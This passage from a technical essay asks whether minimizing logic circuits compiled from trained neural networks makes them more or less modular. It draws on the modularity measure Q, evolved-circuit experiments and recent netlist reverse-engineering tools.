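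Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated the difference on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used the full netlist of an early processor with 3,510 transistors to simulate it running three video games. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which that game happens to need, but a careless observer might conclude that they are specific to a game such as Donkey Kong.

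An engineer explains the processor in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle that fetches and executes instructions. The single-transistor experiments revealed none of this, even with a perfect netlist and unlimited data. A comparable account of the MNIST network would have to explain why its 250 votes for a 2 usually outnumber those for the other digits when the image shows a 2. The eXpLogic map shows that bright pixels near the bottom count in favour of a 2, but not how the gates combine them.

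## Do smaller circuits come out more modular?

Engineers can explain a processor because it has parts, such as registers and an arithmetic unit, that do mostly separate jobs. If minimization divided a trained network's circuit into parts like these, a person could study them one at a time. Minimization could also tangle parts that used to be separate. No one appears to have published measurements of a trained network's modularity before and after minimization, so the closest evidence comes from small circuits and networks that researchers evolved by computer.

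### Measuring modularity

The usual measure treats a circuit as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as connections. For a given division of the nodes into modules, it is

Q = sum over modules s of [l_s/L − (d_s/2L)²].

L is the number of connections in the whole graph, l_s is the number inside module s, and d_s is the sum of the connection counts of the module's nodes. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the module, and the second is the share expected if the same nodes were connected at random. A program searches for the division with the highest Q. This maximum is 0 for a graph that is best left in one piece and close to 1 for a graph with many well-separated modules.

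The two majority neurons that can share the gates ab and a + b are a good test case. One has inputs a, b and c, and the other has inputs a, b and d. Built separately, each neuron has four gates connected by three wires.

| Circuit | Gates | Wires between gates | Best division | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 8 | 6 | one module per neuron | 2 · (3/6 − (6/12)²) = 0.50 |
| Shared gates | 6 | 6 | two modules of three gates | 2 · (2/6 − (6/12)²) = 0.17 |

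Sharing gates between the two neurons reduces the circuit from eight gates to six and lowers its modularity by two thirds. The remaining gates form a ring, which cannot be divided into parts that match the two neurons.

However, this result depends on whether the inputs a, b, c and d count as nodes. If they do, the best Q is 0.29 for both circuits, so sharing did not reduce modularity. The best division of the shared circuit then puts a, b, ab and a + b in one reusable module and the rest of each neuron in its own module.

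Q also depends on size. A ring of six gates scores 0.17, but a ring of 100 gates, cut into ten pieces of ten, scores 0.80, although it has no more structure than the small one. *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (2025) warns against using raw Q to compare networks of different sizes or with different numbers of modules. Minimization changes a circuit's size, so a fair test has to compare each circuit with randomly rewired circuits of the same size.

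### How minimization joins parts and separates them

Neurons in the same layer often have the same inputs, so a tool that optimizes them together, as NullaNet does, finds many gates to share. Editing a shared gate to change one neuron also changes the other neurons that use it.

Optimizing across neurons can also remove a neuron's output from the circuit. Suppose one neuron computes ab, and its output goes only to a second neuron, which computes a(ab)′. The second formula simplifies to ab′, so a tool that optimizes both neurons together will build ab′ directly. No wire then carries ab, so a person looking for the first neuron in the netlist won't find it. The registers between LogicNets' layers prevent this, but many other circuits don't have them.

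Factoring can have the opposite effect. The sum of products

ac + ad + bc + bd

takes seven gates, and every product mixes one of a and b with one of c and d. The factored form (a + b)(c + d) takes three. One of its gates depends only on a and b, another only on c and d, and the third joins them. This circuit is smaller and divides more naturally into parts.

Boolean algebra alone doesn't determine whether smaller circuits are more modular. If two functions have different inputs, the minimizer can share little logic between them and may make the boundary between them clearer, but if their inputs overlap, keeping the functions separate limits how many gates it can save.

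### The smallest evolved circuit is not modular

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits of NAND gates (an AND followed by an inverter) for goals such as (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w). Their program started with random circuits and, over thousands of generations, copied the best performers with random changes. Circuits that evolved toward one fixed goal were not modular, even though the goal could be split into sub-problems. Modular circuits appeared when the goal kept changing but its sub-problems stayed the same, for example when the AND joining the two XORs became an OR. *Facilitated Variation*, a later study from the same group, also found non-modular circuits for a fixed goal, in this case two XORs joined by an OR.

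*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009), a follow-up study, reports the most useful experiment on the question of size, because it penalized circuits for each gate. The experiment evolved four neighbouring populations of 1,000 circuits each, with some migration between them. Each goal combined XOR or EQ (1 when two bits are equal) on two pairs of inputs. In some runs, one population died out every 100 generations and migrants from its neighbours replaced it. The modularity score is a rescaled version of Q, which is near 0 for non-modular networks and usually above 0.3 for modular ones.

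| Goals of the four populations | Extinctions | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Same | no | 0.15 |
| Same | yes | 0.14 |
| Different | no | 0.16 |
| Different | yes | 0.40 |

Only the last group had to adapt repeatedly to new combinations of familiar sub-problems. Its circuits contained separate blocks for XOR, EQ and AND, which migrants could recombine when they colonized an empty place.

The modular circuits were larger by one gate on average. For the goal (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z), the modular circuit has 12 NAND gates, five for each EQ and two for the AND. The circuits that evolved without extinctions had 11, the minimum for this function. A perfect minimizer given the modular circuit would therefore return an 11-gate circuit, very likely without a clean division into blocks.

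One gate in 12 is a small difference, and it may depend on the restriction to NAND gates. But the example shows that the smallest circuit isn't always the most modular. Kashtan and colleagues also sampled, without evolution, about 300 circuits that perfectly computed another of the goals. The modularity of these circuits varied widely, so a function doesn't determine how modular its circuit is.

### Penalizing connections instead of gates

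Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, got the opposite result. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether each half of an eight-pixel image contained an object. Some runs selected only for correct answers. Others also selected for low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Each version ran 50 times for 25,000 generations.

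| | Correct answers only | Connection cost added |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both" became "either" | 65 | 3 |

The networks with a connection cost also had fewer nodes and connections. In a search for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, networks with perfect performance appeared at almost every combination, but those with the lowest connection costs were modular. This explains why selecting for correct answers alone didn't produce modules, since it didn't favor perfect networks with low connection costs over non-modular ones with high connection costs.

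Part of the rise in Q may be a side effect of fewer connections. Clune and colleagues found that networks with lower connection costs tended to have higher Q even among random networks that solved nothing. The connection cost also raised modularity on a task that needs all eight pixels together, though less than on the task that splits into two halves. The separation of left from right inputs is better evidence because it matches the structure of the problem. Two sets of XOR tasks gave similar results. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues later found, in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, with modules combined into larger ones.

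Clune and colleagues got modular networks even when they penalized only the number of connections, but a penalty on the number of gates can leave circuits non-modular. One difference is that a neuron can lose a connection and keep working, so a network can become sparser without losing nodes. A NAND gate always has two inputs, so the number of wires into gates is always twice the number of gates. In a netlist of two-input gates, penalizing connections is therefore the same as penalizing gates, and Kashtan's circuits already had the minimum number of gates.

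Two circuits with the same number of gates can need very different amounts of wiring, and a shared gate may need long wires to reach everything that uses it. Clune and colleagues mention that another group found the same effect from penalizing connections when optimizing chip architectures. A minimizer that penalized wire length early on might therefore preserve more modules than one that minimizes the number of AIG nodes. Nobody seems to have tried this on a trained network.

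### What is missing for trained networks

Minimizers have already been tested on trained neurons. In the IWLS (2022) contest, 32 of the 100 functions were neurons from LogicNets, each with 12 input bits and three output bits. But each neuron was a separate problem, so the contest couldn't test how minimization affects the boundaries between neurons.

An ordinary trained network may have few modules even before it is minimized, and whether it has them can depend on how it was trained. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks trained on a task with separable parts formed four clear clusters of connections when the noise added during training depended on the strength of the signal. With simple additive noise, the connections stayed dense and mixed.

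A direct test would take fairly few resources. Someone could compile a LogicNets-sized network neuron by neuron, minimize it as a whole, and compare the modularity of both circuits with that of randomly rewired ones, using an untrained network as a control. Kashtan's circuits suggest that minimization would reduce modularity where neurons share inputs, but circuits of a dozen NAND gates are weak evidence about one with 100,000.

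### Recovering blocks from a flat netlist

If minimization hides the modules, it may still be possible to recover them. Hardware engineers have this problem with ordinary chips. *Highway to HAL* (2019) notes that when synthesis flattens a design, the netlist loses its descriptive labels, module boundaries and hierarchy. People who want to check a chip for tampering, or to copy it, then try to restore this information.

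*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, 77 of them about netlists. Some methods look for groups of gates with many connections within the group and few to the rest of the circuit, which is the idea behind Q. Others rely on the habits of hardware designers. For example, designers usually apply the same computation to each bit of a number, so the logic around the bits looks alike. To find an adder, a program can search for half adders, in which an XOR gate computes the sum of two bits and an AND gate computes the carry.

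Neural networks can learn such patterns too. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) describes a system that predicts where an adder begins and ends using two networks, one that follows the wires forwards and one that follows them backwards. *ReVEAL* (2025) infers the overall design of an optimized multiplier. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) works on lookup-table netlists that Vivado had fully flattened, the same kind of output LogicNets produces.

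Karadağ and colleagues criticize the evidence for many of these methods. Some papers tested only netlists in which synthesis had not merged logic across module boundaries, so they did not test the difficulty that minimization creates. The reviewers could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, mainly because the necessary code or data for the others was unpublished.

Two systems from November 2026 do much better by combining language models with formal proofs. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovered the arithmetic in all 30 netlists of a 2022 contest, while two earlier tools recovered it in 23 and 26. The largest netlist had 91,584 gates and computed a sum of 13 products. On 100 truth tables from a newer contest, RTLREX found number-level formulas for 80 and only bit-by-bit logic for the other 20. *AI-Assisted AIG Optimization for IWLS 2026 Programming Contest*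 (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists those 20 as "unknown" families, some of which shuffle or route bits in unusual ways.

The second system, LOCA, recovers readable hardware code from circuits with memory. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, count a recovery as successful if the code is provably equivalent to the netlist and eliminates more than 60% of its Boolean operators. LOCA succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of language model and circuit. Giving the model the whole netlist at once succeeded for six.

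They also tested whether graph modules are useful units for understanding a circuit. They cut the netlists of two circuits, of about 900 and 1,200 gates, either into pieces with few wires between them or into communities found by the Leiden algorithm, a common method for maximizing Q. None of the 12 runs succeeded, and the resulting code never eliminated more than 30% of the operators. When they instead cut the same circuits into pieces that each contained the complete logic behind a group of related registers, eight of nine runs succeeded. A high Q therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit's modules are meaningful, and the meaningful parts may have many wires between them.

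The recovered code seemed easier to understand, at least for a language model. Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly answered 44% of questions about one circuit's behaviour when it was shown versions close to the netlist, and 82% to 87% when it was shown versions with at least 40% of the operators removed.

None of these papers tests a circuit made from a trained neural network, and it isn't clear how much their methods would find in one. LOCA's grouping depends on registers. In LogicNets, the registers hold the neurons' outputs, so the logic feeding a group of registers would often be just one neuron. RTLREX fits whole-number coefficients to a circuit's inputs and outputs. This might recover a neuron's weighted sum, but that would mostly restore the weights that the compiler had replaced with a table.

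Learned gate networks are harder for recovery tools to analyze, because no engineer built their hidden layers from adders or other standard blocks. A tool would probably find the adders that count the votes for each class, since those are standard hardware. But the gates that produce those votes may contain no block that matches one in a library of known designs.
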